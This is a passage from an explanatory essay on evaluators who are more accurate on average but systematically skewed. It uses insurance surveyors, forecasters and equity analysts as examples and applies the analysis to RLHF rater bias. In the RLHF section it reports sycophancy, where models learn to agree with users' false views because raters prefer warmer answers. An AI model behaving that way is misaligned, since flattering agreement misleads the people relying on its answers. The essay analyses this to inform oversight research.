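# Systematic Skew from Human Evaluators Who Improve Average Accuracy

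## How an evaluator can be more accurate and more biased at once

People and statistical models often estimate the same things, such as a company's future profits or the quality of a chatbot's answer. A person may have information the model lacks, which makes the person's estimates more accurate on average. The same person may also have a reason to estimate too high or too low, or just a habit of doing so, and the remaining errors then tend to fall in the same direction. This tendency is called skew, or directional bias. It does the most damage when someone adds up or averages many judgments, which is close to what developers do when they train AI systems on human feedback.

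In a hypothetical example, an insurer needs to estimate the repair costs of 100 damaged houses, in thousands of pounds. Its statistical benchmark is a model's forecast based only on recorded data (here the size, age and location of each house). The benchmark's errors average 0, with a standard deviation of 10. The insurer also employs a surveyor who visits each house and sees damage missing from the data, such as a cracked beam. The surveyor's errors have a standard deviation of 6, but they average +4 because the surveyor would rather guess high than explain a shortfall later.

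The usual measure of accuracy is the mean squared error (MSE), which equals the squared mean error plus the variance of the errors. The MSE is 0² + 10² = 100 for the benchmark and 4² + 6² = 52 for the surveyor. Taking square roots gives a typical error of 10 for the benchmark and about 7.2 for the surveyor, so the surveyor is the better choice for pricing a single house.

The insurer, though, has to set aside money for all 100 houses together. If the errors are independent from house to house, the benchmark's total has a standard deviation of 10 × √100 = 100. The surveyor's random errors give the total a standard deviation of only 6 × √100 = 60, but the bias of 4 recurs at every house and adds 400. The surveyor's typical error in the total is therefore √(400² + 60²), or about 404.

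| Houses in the total | Benchmark's typical error | Surveyor's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7.2 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 |
| 25 | 50 | 104 |
| 100 | 100 | 404 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 40,004 |

The two tie at four houses. From the fifth house on, the less accurate forecaster gives the better total, and the gap keeps growing.

### Why averaging removes scatter and leaves skew

Scatter cancels because it has no consistent direction. An estimate that is 7 too high on one house partly offsets one that is 5 too low on another. The total error from scatter grows only with the square root of the number of houses, so the error per house shrinks. The benchmark's falls from 10 for one house to 1 for the average of 100. The surveyor's +4 is in the same direction on every house, so averaging leaves it at 4.

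Measurement specialists have long distinguished systematic error from random error. JCGM, the joint committee that maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, defines systematic error as the component of measurement error that "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner" when someone repeats the measurement. Random error varies unpredictably, and its long-run average is generally taken to be zero. A Macmillan statistics textbook uses atomic clocks as an example. The international bureau of weights and measures averages the readings of many clocks because an average is more reliable than one reading, but the textbook adds that there is no similarly simple way to reduce bias, which requires a better instrument.

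Average accuracy doesn't show how much of the error comes from lean and how much from scatter. The surveyor's MSE fell from 100 to 52 because the reduction in scatter took away 64 and the lean added back 16. A second surveyor with no lean and a standard deviation of about 7.2 would also have an MSE of 52, but the typical error in the total for 100 houses would be about 72 instead of 404. A manager who looked only at the MSE could not distinguish these two surveyors from each other, or from a third with the same MSE who leans 4 too low. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman made the general point in an interview with Nesterak, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*. He said that the average of the errors and their variability count equally in the MSE, so the same MSE can be mostly one or mostly the other.

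Agreement between evaluators is no better as a test. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an extract on Maria Shriver's site from the book *Noise* by Kahneman and colleagues, compares judgments to shots at a target. Someone looking at the back of the target, where there is no bullseye, can see whether the shots are tight or scattered, but not whether they are off centre. Similarly, an organisation can measure its noise without knowing any right answers, by giving the same case to several employees who do the same job and comparing their judgments. Nesterak cites a case from the book in which insurance executives expected their underwriters to differ by about 10 percent, but the actual figure was about 55 percent. If those underwriters had all erred high by the same amount, the exercise would not have detected the error. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) warn that people who rate AI output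 can also be consistent but inaccurate, and that their errors include systematic patterns as well as random ones.

### Training from human feedback, step by step

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's opinions of AI answers to change the AI system. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe, which starts with a language model that has already learned to answer questions in a conversational format.

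1. Someone writes a prompt. Suppose the writer mentions that a daily vitamin C tablet prevents colds and asks what dose is best.
2. The model produces two responses. One praises the habit and gives a dose. The other explains that for most people the tablets do not prevent colds, and then gives a safe upper limit.
3. A rater, a person who judges AI outputs, picks the better response. Some developers let raters say how strongly they prefer it, on a scale of five or eight points, but commonly reduce the answer to a plain choice before training. The recorded choices are the preference data. Lambert points out that the chosen response need not be correct. It only has to be better than the other one.
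4. Developers train a reward model on the preference data. This is usually a modified copy of the language model that gives any response a single score, and training adjusts it until the responses that raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected.
5. Developers train the language model itself, which at this stage goes by the name of the policy. It writes responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty stops the policy from drifting too far from where it began. In the basic recipe no rater reads these responses, because the reward model stands in for the raters.

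The link between choices and scores in step 4 is normally the Bradley–Terry model. If the reward model gives response A the score r(A) and response B the score r(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Two options with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises an option's chance to about 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A survey with the same main title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes this as inferring a hidden reward function from noisy human preferences that may also vary between people.

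The survey also covers methods, such as direct preference optimisation, that skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the choices. Developers also use AI systems instead of people as judges. Lambert reports that these synthetic preferences perform about as well as human ones in academic work, but that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. The people in step 3 therefore still matter, and neither approach removes bias from the choices they supply.

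### Where a lean could enter

A rater who overrates every response by the same amount does not skew comparisons between responses, because adding 4 to both scores in the formula leaves the result unchanged. The surveyor's +4 therefore has no exact counterpart in preference data. The closest counterpart is a bias toward responses with a particular feature, which affects the comparison whenever one response in a pair has more of that feature than the other.

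This can most obviously happen when a rater chooses between answers. Lambert lists several known rater biases, including preferences for longer answers and certain formatting, and a tendency to judge an answer by its opening words. Raters' preferences can also produce sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user's stated or implied view when it is wrong. For example, a rater who prefers the warmer answer about vitamin C rewards the false one. Lambert notes that developers often don't think to cover such preferences in the criteria they write for raters.

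Some biases may come from how developers organise the work. Lambert credits the researcher John Schulman with inspiring the question of whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the responses, since people may reward agreement with what they have just said. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesise that raters under sustained strain, for instance from reading distressing material all day, might come to favour responses that offer immediate emotional validation. The public evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderation, not from ranking AI responses, but their arithmetic applies to any bias that raters share. If the bias affects 20 percent of choices and raises the chance of picking the favoured type of response by 15 percentage points in each, that type's share of picks across the whole dataset rises by 3 points.

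Bias can also arise after the raters have finished. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares people with models that predict preferences, using pairs of responses built to isolate one suspect feature at a time. The models' preferences went against the human majority in 39.4 percent of evaluations, so a bias in a reward model does not prove that most raters share it. The raters may still contribute to it, since the paper looks for the origin of these preferences in the training data and suggests that the standard pipeline magnifies subtle quirks there.

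Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, argue that policy training, the last step, can amplify a skew but cannot create one, so the skew must originate in the reward. They attribute any systematic skew in a reward learned from preferences to the feedback. That is right if the reward model faithfully reproduces its raters' preferences. The 39.4 percent figure is a reason to doubt that actual reward models always do, so anyone who finds a skewed policy has to check the raters' choices before blaming the raters.

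### Why the training set behaves like the total

The developer fits one reward model to all of the comparisons at once, so the raters' errors combine. Careless clicks for the worse response push the scores in different directions and tend to cancel out. But a taste that many raters share pushes the scores the same way in every comparison where it applies, so its effect accumulates.

Suppose raters choose the warmer of two otherwise equally good responses 53 percent of the time instead of 50. In 100 such comparisons, chance typically moves the share by about 5 points, which is enough to hide the 3-point lean. In 10,000 comparisons, chance moves it by about half a point, and in a million, by about a twentieth of a point, one-sixtieth of the lean. With more data from the same raters, the lean remains and the reward model estimates it more precisely.

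This calculation assumes that raters err independently, and they may not. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 raters in groups of 200 who share working conditions, with an assumed correlation of 0.1 between the judgments of people in the same group. Those 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. No one has measured this correlation for RLHF raters, but if it is close to 0.1, scatter cancels much more slowly than the number of raters would suggest, and the 3-point lean does not change.

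The same contrast comes up in research on debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue opposite sides and a human helps decide the outcome. A post from the UK's AI Security Institute, *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, treats the human as a source of answers that a larger procedure can query. Sampling enough answers can correct for random mistakes, but when the human is systematically wrong, the procedure has to use different questions.

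The comparison with the insurer's total is limited because a person who reads one chatbot answer is like someone pricing one house. For that reader, the accuracy that raters add may matter far more than a slight bias. But the chatbot applies the same bias to everyone else it answers, and a reader with one question can't notice it.

### Two questions about raters

Human feedback has this problem if raters add both accuracy and skew. Raters add accuracy if training on their choices gets closer to the right answer than training on some cheaper signal would. Whether they do so and whether they add skew are separate empirical questions, and the surveyor example shows that answering one does not settle the other. If raters add skew but no accuracy, the developer has little reason to keep paying them. If they add both, dropping them loses knowledge that nothing else supplies. JCGM's vocabulary notes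 that one can correct for a systematic error once one knows it. Subtracting 4 from each of the surveyor's estimates reduces the typical error in the total for 100 houses from 404 to 60, well below the benchmark's 100.

It is hard to learn that the number is 4, because that takes a reference value from outside the judgments themselves. Forecasting routinely provides such values, so the best evidence on the pattern concerns equity analysts and sales managers who adjust the output of forecasting software. *Noise in Expectations* (de Silva and Thesmar, 2024) found that analysts' forecasts were better than statistical ones over short horizons and worse over long ones. Both groups have private information and a stake in the answer. The true figure eventually becomes known in both cases, but it never does for most choices between two AI responses.

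## Separating bias, noise and information

When the true figure arrives, anyone who kept the forecasts can work out each error as the forecast minus the outcome. A positive error then means that the forecast was too high. Call one error e and the average of all the errors m. Then

e = m + (e − m),

and squaring both sides gives

e² = m² + 2m(e − m) + (e − m)².

Averaging over all the forecasts removes the middle term, because deviations from an average always sum to zero. This leaves

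MSE = (mean error)² + error spread,

where the error spread is the variance of the errors. It accounts for 36 of the surveyor's 52.

The identity holds for any list of errors, whatever caused them, so it doesn't show where the 36 comes from. Some of that spread may come from rot behind the plaster that nobody could have seen, and some from the surveyor's mood on the day. A better procedure can reduce only the part due to mood.

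### Adding what the evaluator knows

de Silva and Thesmar split the error further by comparing the human with a statistical benchmark. They treat the outcome as a sum of three parts: x, which the recorded data predict; z, which only the human's extra knowledge predicts; and ε, which neither predicts. The human's forecast also has three parts:

outcome = x + z + ε
forecast = g + z + η

Here g is what the human makes of the recorded data, which may differ from x, and η is random scatter. The benchmark forecasts x, so it misses both z and ε, and its MSE is var(z) + var(ε). The human's error is (g − x) + η − ε, because z appears in both lines and cancels. If these parts are uncorrelated, the human's MSE is the average of (g − x)² plus var(η) plus var(ε). Subtracting one MSE from the other removes var(ε) and gives their Proposition 1:

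human MSE − benchmark MSE = bias + judgment noise − information advantage

- Bias is the average of (g − x)², the squared gap between the human's reading of the recorded data and the best reading of it.
- Judgment noise is var(η), the scatter that has nothing to do with the outcome or with anything the human knows.
- Information advantage is var(z), the amount by which the human's extra knowledge would reduce the MSE if the human used it perfectly.

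Suppose a visit to each house reveals damage that accounts for 80 of the benchmark's MSE of 100. The surveyor's errors then break down like this:

| Source of error | Benchmark | Surveyor |
|---|---|---|
| Damage that a visit reveals | 80 | 0 |
| Damage that nobody can foresee | 20 | 20 |
| Bias | 0 | 16 |
| Judgment noise | 0 | 16 |
| MSE | 100 | 52 |

The difference between the two is 16 + 16 − 80 = −48. The surveyor is more accurate because the information from the visit reduces error by more than the surveyor's bias and noise increase it.

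### Estimating the three terms

Nobody observes g, z or η directly, but Proposition 2 recovers the three terms from forecasts, outcomes and public data, using two prediction models.

1. Train a model to predict the outcome from the public data. Its prediction estimates x.
2. Train another model of the same kind to predict the human's forecast from the same data. Its prediction estimates g.
3. Average the squared gap between the two predictions. This is the bias.
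4. Subtract each prediction from the thing it predicts. The leftover outcome is z + ε and the leftover forecast is z + η.
5. Take the covariance of the two leftovers. They have only z in common, so the covariance is the information advantage.
6. Subtract that covariance from the variance of the leftover forecast. What remains is the judgment noise.

Step 5 contributes most to separating information from noise. If analysts forecast more profit than a company's accounts suggest, and actual profit also exceeds that level, the analysts probably had information that the accounts lacked. If their departures from the accounts are unrelated to later profits, those departures are noise.

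de Silva and Thesmar applied this to US companies that reported annual earnings between 1990 and 2020. The human forecast was the median of the analysts' forecasts issued within 45 days of the previous year's results, so their noise term is what survives after a median has already removed some of it. The public data came from company accounts and share prices, and the models learned from rolling five-year windows to avoid using the future. At the one-year horizon the information advantage outweighed bias and noise together.

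The estimates depend on the quality of the benchmark model. A weak model leaves more for the analysts to explain and makes them look better informed than they are, so de Silva and Thesmar used machine learning rather than a simple regression. Public facts missing from the dataset also count as the analysts' information.

The method also assumes that people give their private information the right weight. If the surveyor overreacts to visible damage by 20 percent, the forecast contains 1.2z. The estimated information advantage is then 96 instead of 80, and the estimated noise is 35.2 instead of 16. The total still matches the difference in MSE, so the insurer could not tell from the total that the split is wrong. De Silva and Thesmar have a version that allows for misweighting, but it assumes that the number of analysts following a company is unrelated to their private information, and they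 were not confident enough in that assumption to put the results in their main text.

The method can also count a bias as noise. Suppose the surveyor adds 8 whenever an owner complains loudly and nothing otherwise, half of the owners complain, and complaints are unrelated to damage or to anything in the insurer's records. The average lean is +4, which gives a bias term of 16. The variation between 0 and 8 also has a variance of 16, and the method counts it as noise because the records can't predict it, even though all of it could be a regular response to complaints.

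### Reading the bias and noise terms

The bias term has no sign, because squaring removes it. A surveyor who adds 4 to every house's estimate, one who subtracts 4 from every estimate, and one who adds 4 for old houses and subtracts 4 for new ones all have a bias term of 16. If half of the houses are old, the third surveyor's mean error is zero, so the bias adds nothing to the total for 100 houses, while each of the other two surveyors' totals is off by 400.

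In general, the bias term equals the squared mean error plus the variance of the predictable errors across cases. A large bias term therefore means that the errors were predictable, but not necessarily that the forecasts were too high. Calling analysts optimistic also requires the signed mean error, which is the average of forecast minus outcome. If the errors might change direction between groups of cases, it requires that average for each group.

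A more accurate evaluator can also be a noisier one. The benchmark has no judgment noise and the surveyor adds 16, yet the surveyor's error spread is 36, compared with 100 for the benchmark, entirely because of what the surveyor learns on the visit. Noise can also rise when an evaluator improves. If the surveyor starts using a damp meter, the information advantage might rise from 80 to 90, but the readings depend on where the surveyor happens to press the meter, so the noise might rise from 16 to 20. The unforeseeable part would then fall to 10 and the MSE would fall from 52 to 46. Two surveyors with such meters who visit the same house would tend to differ by more than before, although both are more accurate.

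### What the best forecasters do differently

The three-part split has a forerunner in the bias-information-noise (BIN) model, which *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) developed for forecasts of yes-or-no events. In the paper's example, a forecaster gives the probability that two tosses of a fair coin both come up heads, which is 25 percent. If the forecaster learns the result of the first toss, the answer becomes 0 or 50 percent, and this variation is information because it tracks the outcome. A forecaster who mistakenly relies on an unrelated toss also answers 0 or 50 percent, but that variation is noise. A forecaster who learns nothing about either toss but wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time answers 36 percent, and that error is bias.

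The full model gives every event a hidden score, Z\*, and the event happens if the score is positive. Each forecaster has an impression, Z, of that score. Then

- bias = mean of Z − mean of Z\*
- information = covariance of Z and Z\*
- noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z\*

Information and noise have the same form as in de Silva and Thesmar's Proposition 2, but bias here keeps its sign, so a positive bias means the probabilities are too high. To make the sign mean the same thing for every question, Satopää and colleagues recoded the questions so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo.

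Their data came from a geopolitical forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. A typical question was whether Serbia would become a candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. At the end of each year, the organisers named the most accurate 2 percent of participants "superforecasters" and grouped them into teams. The figures below are for forecasts made 30 days before the answer was known. The Brier score is the mean squared error of a probability forecast, so lower scores are better.

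| | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | +0.36 | −0.09 |
| Information (1 is perfect) | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Noise | 1.02 | 0.28 |
| Brier score | 0.19 | 0.08 |

Superforecasters had less bias, less noise and more information than the untrained group, but lower noise contributed most to their advantage. It accounted for a reduction equal to 23.5 percent of the untrained group's Brier score, against 15.0 percent for lower bias and 8.1 percent for more information. Even a training course that the organisers had designed to reduce biases worked almost entirely by reducing noise. The superforecasters were selected for their accuracy, so the comparison does not show what would make an ordinary forecaster good. "Noise" is a broad category here that includes overconfidence and, as Satopää and colleagues acknowledge, could include systematic effects missing from their model.

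About ten days before the deadline, superforecasters still had less noise and more information than ordinary trained teams, but slightly more bias toward underestimating change. Satopää and colleagues suspect that some were gambling. Moving a forecast from 5 percent to almost zero earns a slightly better score nearly every time, and a participant who wanted to finish first might accept the rare large penalty. They can't confirm the motive, but the pattern matters for human feedback because the most accurate people in the tournament, who had a stake in the result, were more biased than less accurate people.

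Pooling forecasts would not have removed such a bias. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise.

### From estimates to choices between two answers

A rater who picks the better of two responses gives no number to subtract from the truth, so the decomposition needs a different form. A natural one extends the Bradley–Terry formula. Let σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), and let

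P(choose A) = σ(k × quality difference + b × feature difference).

Both differences are A minus B. The feature is something that should not affect the choice, such as length once quality is accounted for. The rater's discrimination, k, is how strongly they respond to real quality, and their skew, b, is how strongly they respond to the feature.

Suppose that in each pair, one response is better by one unit and one is longer by one unit, and that the longer response is better in half of the pairs. A weak rater with no length bias has k = 0.5 and b = 0. A sharper rater who likes long responses has k = 1.5 and b = 0.5.

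| | Even-handed rater | Sharper, skewed rater |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the better answer when it is longer | 62% | 88% |
| Picks the better answer when it is shorter | 62% | 73% |
| Picks the better answer overall | 62% | 81% |
| Picks the longer answer overall | 50% | 57.5% |
| Picks the longer answer when quality is equal | 50% | 62% |

The sharper rater is more accurate than the even-handed rater on both kinds of pair, even those where the preference for length favours the worse answer. A developer who checked only accuracy would therefore hire the sharper rater. But about 69 percent of that rater's mistakes favour the longer answer, while the even-handed rater's mistakes are split equally between longer and shorter answers.

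The ratio b/k measures how much quality one unit of the feature can offset in the rater's choices. With b = 0.5 and k = 1.5, one extra unit of length counts as much as a third of a unit of quality. A reward model that reproduces these choices will rank a longer answer above a better one whenever the gap in quality is less than a third of the gap in length.

A developer can improve raters by reducing the random scatter in their impressions or by giving them better information about quality. Scatter lowers both k and b, so reducing it raises both and leaves the exchange rate unchanged. If less scatter doubled the skewed rater's values to k = 3 and b = 1, accuracy would rise from 81 to 93 percent, but the longer answer would win 73 percent of equal-quality pairs instead of 62. Better information, for example from checking the facts in each response, raises k without raising b, which reduces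 the length premium. Choices alone don't show which of these happened, because k depends on both how much the rater knows about quality and how consistently the rater judges it.

The 57.5 percent does not prove skew either. A rater with k = 1.5 and no skew would produce the same figure if the longer answer were better in 62 percent of pairs. Estimating b therefore requires some measure of quality, or pairs of equal quality. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) applies this logic to AI judges by separating their preferences between same-quality responses from their ability to spot a response that was built to be better.

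Public leaderboards, where visitors vote between two anonymous models, fit equations of nearly the same form. *RSI Arena* (2026) estimates a coefficient for answer length alongside each model's rating. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of a French leaderboard, does the same for several presentation features. These equations use a model's rating as a proxy for the quality of its answers, so they can't account for one answer being unusually good. If a model's longer answers are also more thorough, the length coefficient reflects some real quality as well as voters' preference for length. *What Wins a Vote?* warns against treating the adjusted ratings as measures of skill alone.

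### Sensitivity and criterion

Psychologists have a similar pair of terms in signal detection theory, which began with people trying to detect faint signals. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes an observer who receives evidence on each trial from either a "signal" or a "noise" distribution and answers according to whether the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the means of the two distributions in standard deviations. The criterion (c) is the position of the threshold.

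To apply this to raters, treat "the longer answer is better" as the signal. The hit rate is how often the rater picks the longer answer when it is better, and the false-alarm rate is how often the rater picks it when it is worse. With z converting a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve,

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The skewed rater's hit rate of 88 percent and false-alarm rate of 27 percent give d′ = 1.80 and c = −0.28. The negative criterion means the rater is too ready to pick the longer answer. The even-handed rater has d′ = 0.62 and c = 0. Replacing z with the log odds makes the match exact, with sensitivity equal to 2k and the criterion equal to −b.

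The criterion alone can mislead when evaluators differ in sensitivity, for the same reason that b can mislead without k. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) measures how readily language models act, using a logistic threshold that corresponds to −b/k. Across models, that threshold had a correlation of 0.999 with c/d′, while c alone ranked the models less consistently.

Signal detection theory assumes that changing an observer's bias does not change their sensitivity. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this on language models and found it approximately true. Changing the order of the answer options moved the criterion by 0.78 on average and d′ by only 0.16. Human raters may behave differently, but the result supports treating k and b as separate quantities that a developer might change one at a time.

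A nonzero criterion can be reasonable. If longer answers are usually better and the rater can't judge the content, favoring the longer answer is a sensible guess. It will raise the rater's accuracy, but the rater's choices will still train the reward model to give longer answers higher scores.

### Why agreement cannot reveal a shared skew

Choices depend only on the sum k × quality difference + b × feature difference. If we define q′ = quality + (b/k) × feature, this sum equals k × the difference in q′. Skewed raters judging true quality therefore make the same choice on every pair as unskewed raters judging q′. If all raters share the same b and k, and nobody has measured quality separately, no number of raters or comparisons can distinguish the two cases.

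A shared bias can leave agreement rates almost unchanged. Two raters with k = 1.5 who judge the same pairs independently agree on 70 percent of them, whether both have b = 0 or both have b = 0.5. A much stronger shared taste for length, b = 3, raises agreement to 84 percent but lowers accuracy to 59 percent. A developer who selected raters for agreement would therefore prefer these less accurate raters.

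Agreement between annotators remains a popular measure because it is easy to compute. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) reports that annotation teams often treat it as a proxy for the truth. *JABER* (2026), a paper on quality control for human and AI labels, points out that when a method assumes independent judgments, a shared bias counts as strong evidence of correctness. It lists shared interfaces and task contexts as possible sources of correlated judgments among human annotators.

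Comparing raters reveals differences in skew. If one rater has b = 0.2 and another has b = 0.8, their choices will diverge on pairs where the longer answer is slightly worse, and a developer can estimate the gap of 0.6. But raters with values of −0.3 and +0.3 would show the same gap, and the developer can't tell from the data which case applies. Removing the outliers leaves raters who are closer to the group's average b, whatever that average is.

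Using an AI judge does not avoid human evaluators' systematic errors if the developer chooses the judge for matching human labels. *AltRA-Test* (2026) notes that a language model that repeats human annotators' errors will agree with the annotators, and that this limits every test that uses human annotations as the reference.

All of this assumes that quality is one thing. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) argues that this is reasonable for tasks such as recognising digits, but that disagreement about toxicity or sentiment may reflect several coherent interpretations. Some people want longer answers, and for them part of b accurately reflects what they value. A developer has to decide whose idea of quality counts before calling the rest an error.

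## What equity analysts add and distort

Equity analysts follow listed companies, usually for a bank or broker, and publish forecasts of earnings per share (EPS), a company's profit divided by its number of shares. Besides reading the same accounts as everyone else, they question managers and learn things that aren't in any database. They also have a stake in their forecasts. In *The Human Edge Beyond Algorithms*, Ye (2025) lists several motives for optimism that researchers have proposed, including access to a company's managers, trading commissions and the analyst's career.

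De Silva and Thesmar compared the median analyst forecast with machine-learning forecasts of earnings one, two and three years ahead, for US companies outside the financial sector. Their 2021 working paper gives each forecaster's MSE as a percentage of average squared EPS. On this scale perfect foresight scores 0, and forecasting zero profit for every company scores 100. As a no-skill baseline, they also scored a forecast that repeats the latest EPS.

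| Forecast horizon | Analysts | Latest EPS repeated | Best machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 11.0% | 20.1% | 15.6% |
| Two years | 36.7% | 34.9% | 26.2% |
| Three years | 42.4% | 35.1% | 25.1% |

One year ahead, the analysts' error was 29 percent lower than the best machine's, but three years ahead it was 69 percent higher. Two years ahead, the analysts were already slightly less accurate than a forecast that repeats the latest EPS. That result is hard to dismiss, because the repeated-EPS forecast doesn't require anyone to choose or train a model.

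The rows cover different companies. The first includes 47,542 company-years and the last only 10,831, because analysts mostly publish three-year forecasts for larger, older and more profitable companies. This difference may be why the machine's error is slightly lower at three years than at two. It doesn't affect the comparison within each row.

Other researchers get different results with different machines. Campbell, Ham and colleagues found in *Expectations Matter* that 80 percent of the machine forecasts they evaluated failed to beat analysts. They tried more than 3,000 model configurations, according to the University of Georgia's *Can AI beat your analyst?*, so the best one was unusually likely to look impressive. Even so, Ham (2024) found in *Topics in Financial Forecasting Through Machine Learning* that the best machine beat analysts by a meaningful amount only for small companies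 and at longer horizons. By contrast, the NBER's *Are There Predictable Errors in Investor Expectations?* reports machine forecasts of earnings growth that were 63 percent more accurate than the median analyst's. Ham's result agrees with de Silva and Thesmar's that the machines' advantage is at longer horizons.

### Where the advantage comes from, and where it goes

An analyst who falls behind at three years might have run out of useful private knowledge, or might still have it and be burying it under errors. De Silva and Thesmar's split into information, bias and noise can tell these apart. These are their average estimates across seven machine-learning methods:

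| Forecast horizon | Information advantage | Bias | Judgment noise | Bias + noise − information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 5.7% | 2.4% | 1.6% | −1.7% |
| Two years | 4.6% | 11.4% | 5.2% | +11.9% |
| Three years | 5.6% | 12.6% | 8.7% | +15.6% |

(The last column comes from the unrounded figures.)

In one-year forecasts, analysts' extra information removes more error than their bias and noise add. This is the same pattern as in the surveyor example, but in real data. In three-year forecasts, their estimated information advantage is about the same, but their bias and noise are each more than five times as large.

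The figures in this table can't be subtracted from those in the first because the two are scaled differently. The first table shows squared errors in dollars per share, divided by average squared EPS. For the second, de Silva and Thesmar first divided everything by the company's share price, so that a company with few, expensive shares wouldn't dominate, and trimmed extreme values. The 5.7 therefore does not represent 5.7 points of the analysts' 11.0. At each horizon, the same forecasts are more accurate in both tables.

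The estimates vary considerably by method. At three years, bias ranges from 8.4 to 17.0 percent and the information advantage from 4.0 to 8.2 percent. But with all seven methods, the information advantage is larger than bias and noise combined at one year and smaller at two and three years.

A change in the mix of companies could also have produced the trend, so de Silva and Thesmar repeated the analysis on company-years that had forecasts at all three horizons. Bias and noise still rose with the horizon, now in roughly equal steps, and the information advantage stayed about the same.

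According to the abstract of de Silva and Thesmar's 2024 journal version, bias and noise still increase strongly with horizon, but the information advantage "decays rapidly" instead of staying flat. If so, analysts do worse at long horizons both because they have less information that the machine lacks and because they make larger errors. There is a hint of this in the working paper, where one variant let analysts misweight their private information. They overweighted it at long horizons, and the information advantage then declined slightly. Overweighting inflates the estimated advantage, as it did when the surveyor overreacted to visible damage. It seems safest to rely on the one-year information advantage and the growth of bias and noise, not on the three-year figure of 5.6.

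Juodis and Kučinskas (2023), in *Quantifying Noise in Survey Expectations*, used a quite different method, which relies on a pattern that theories of expectations predict individual forecasters will share. They attributed 10 to 30 percent of professional forecasters' mean squared error to noise and found that noise and bias were similar in size. De Silva and Thesmar put noise at about 60 percent of bias, and evidently a forecaster can have a lot of both.

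### Which way the forecasts lean

De Silva and Thesmar's bias term doesn't show whether analysts' forecasts are too high or too low. The simplest evidence of direction is the average of forecast minus outcome, which *Man versus Machine Learning* (van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira, 2023) calculates from monthly US data for 1986 to 2019. Analysts' forecasts were too high on average at every horizon.

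- For quarterly earnings, the excess was 2.8 cents a share one quarter ahead and 7.2 cents three quarters ahead, or about 10 and 21 percent of average actual earnings.
- For annual earnings, it was 15.4 cents one year ahead and 38.4 cents two years ahead, or about 13 and 28 percent.

The average bias accounts for little of the error in a single forecast. At two years, the mean squared error was 2.009, and the squared bias (0.384², or 0.147) was about 7 percent of that. At one year, the share was under 4 percent. An investor valuing one company could reasonably worry more about the other 93 percent of the two-year error, but anyone using the two-year forecasts to judge the whole market's profits would start out 28 percent too high, and including more companies wouldn't reduce that bias.

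The upward skew also varies over time. Van Binsbergen and colleagues found that the average forecast was especially far above actual earnings during the internet bubble of the early 2000s and the financial crisis. When errors rise together across companies, averaging across those companies does not cancel them, even if they would cancel over several decades.

Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2026) are more skeptical of analysts' skill. In *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?*, they describe earnings forecasts as persistently biased and noisy, and conclude that analysts' performance is largely consistent with a random benchmark.

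Van Binsbergen and colleagues tried to measure the bias in each forecast before the outcome was known. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on company accounts, economic data and the analysts' own forecasts. They treated the gap between the analyst's forecast and the model's as the analyst's bias. Then they simulated buying the fifth of stocks whose forecasts were least optimistic relative to the model's and betting against the fifth whose forecasts were most optimistic. The strategy earned 1.54 percent a month beyond what standard risk factors explain.

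Zhang, Zhu and Linnainmaa (2025), in *Man versus Machine Learning Revisited*, traced the alpha to look-ahead bias, which occurs when a simulation uses information that nobody had at the time. The alpha disappeared when they removed the bias, and other machine-learning models did not restore it. They also found that linear models forecast earnings as accurately as the random forest and produced higher trading profits. In January 2025, Van Binsbergen and colleagues posted a corrigendum, which Campbell and colleagues cite. It is the place to start for anyone who wants to use the machine forecasts.

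The upward bias in analysts' forecasts still holds, as does its growth with forecast horizon, because measuring it requires only the forecasts and the companies' reported earnings. The trading profits do not hold up, and the case for random forests over linear models is much weaker. Van Binsbergen and colleagues' finding that managers issue more shares when analysts are too optimistic is now uncertain, since it uses the same machine forecasts to identify which companies had over-optimistic analysts.

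The reanalysis is about one team's model, so it does not directly undermine de Silva and Thesmar's decomposition, which uses a model they built themselves. In their results, too, a more sophisticated model made little difference at one year. Lasso, a linear method that penalises large coefficients, had an error of 15.7 percent, against 15.6 percent for the random forest. The finding that analysts do worse than the latest EPS from the second year on involves no model that could have been trained on future data.

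### Optimism as the price of access

In the surveyor example, the insurer would have lost nothing by getting rid of the lean, because the surveyor would have been just as well informed without it. Analysts may be less well informed without their lean, so getting rid of it could also lose useful information.

Lim (2001), in *Rationality and Analysts' Forecast Bias*, proposed that analysts accept some bias in exchange for better access to management. Managers like favourable forecasts and can be more forthcoming with the analysts who publish them, and this information makes the forecasts more precise. If the gain in precision is larger than the squared bias, an analyst who cares only about total error will choose to be too optimistic.

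Suppose an unbiased analyst has an MSE of 100, all of it error spread. Each unit of optimism, b, earns enough access to reduce the spread by 8. The total is then

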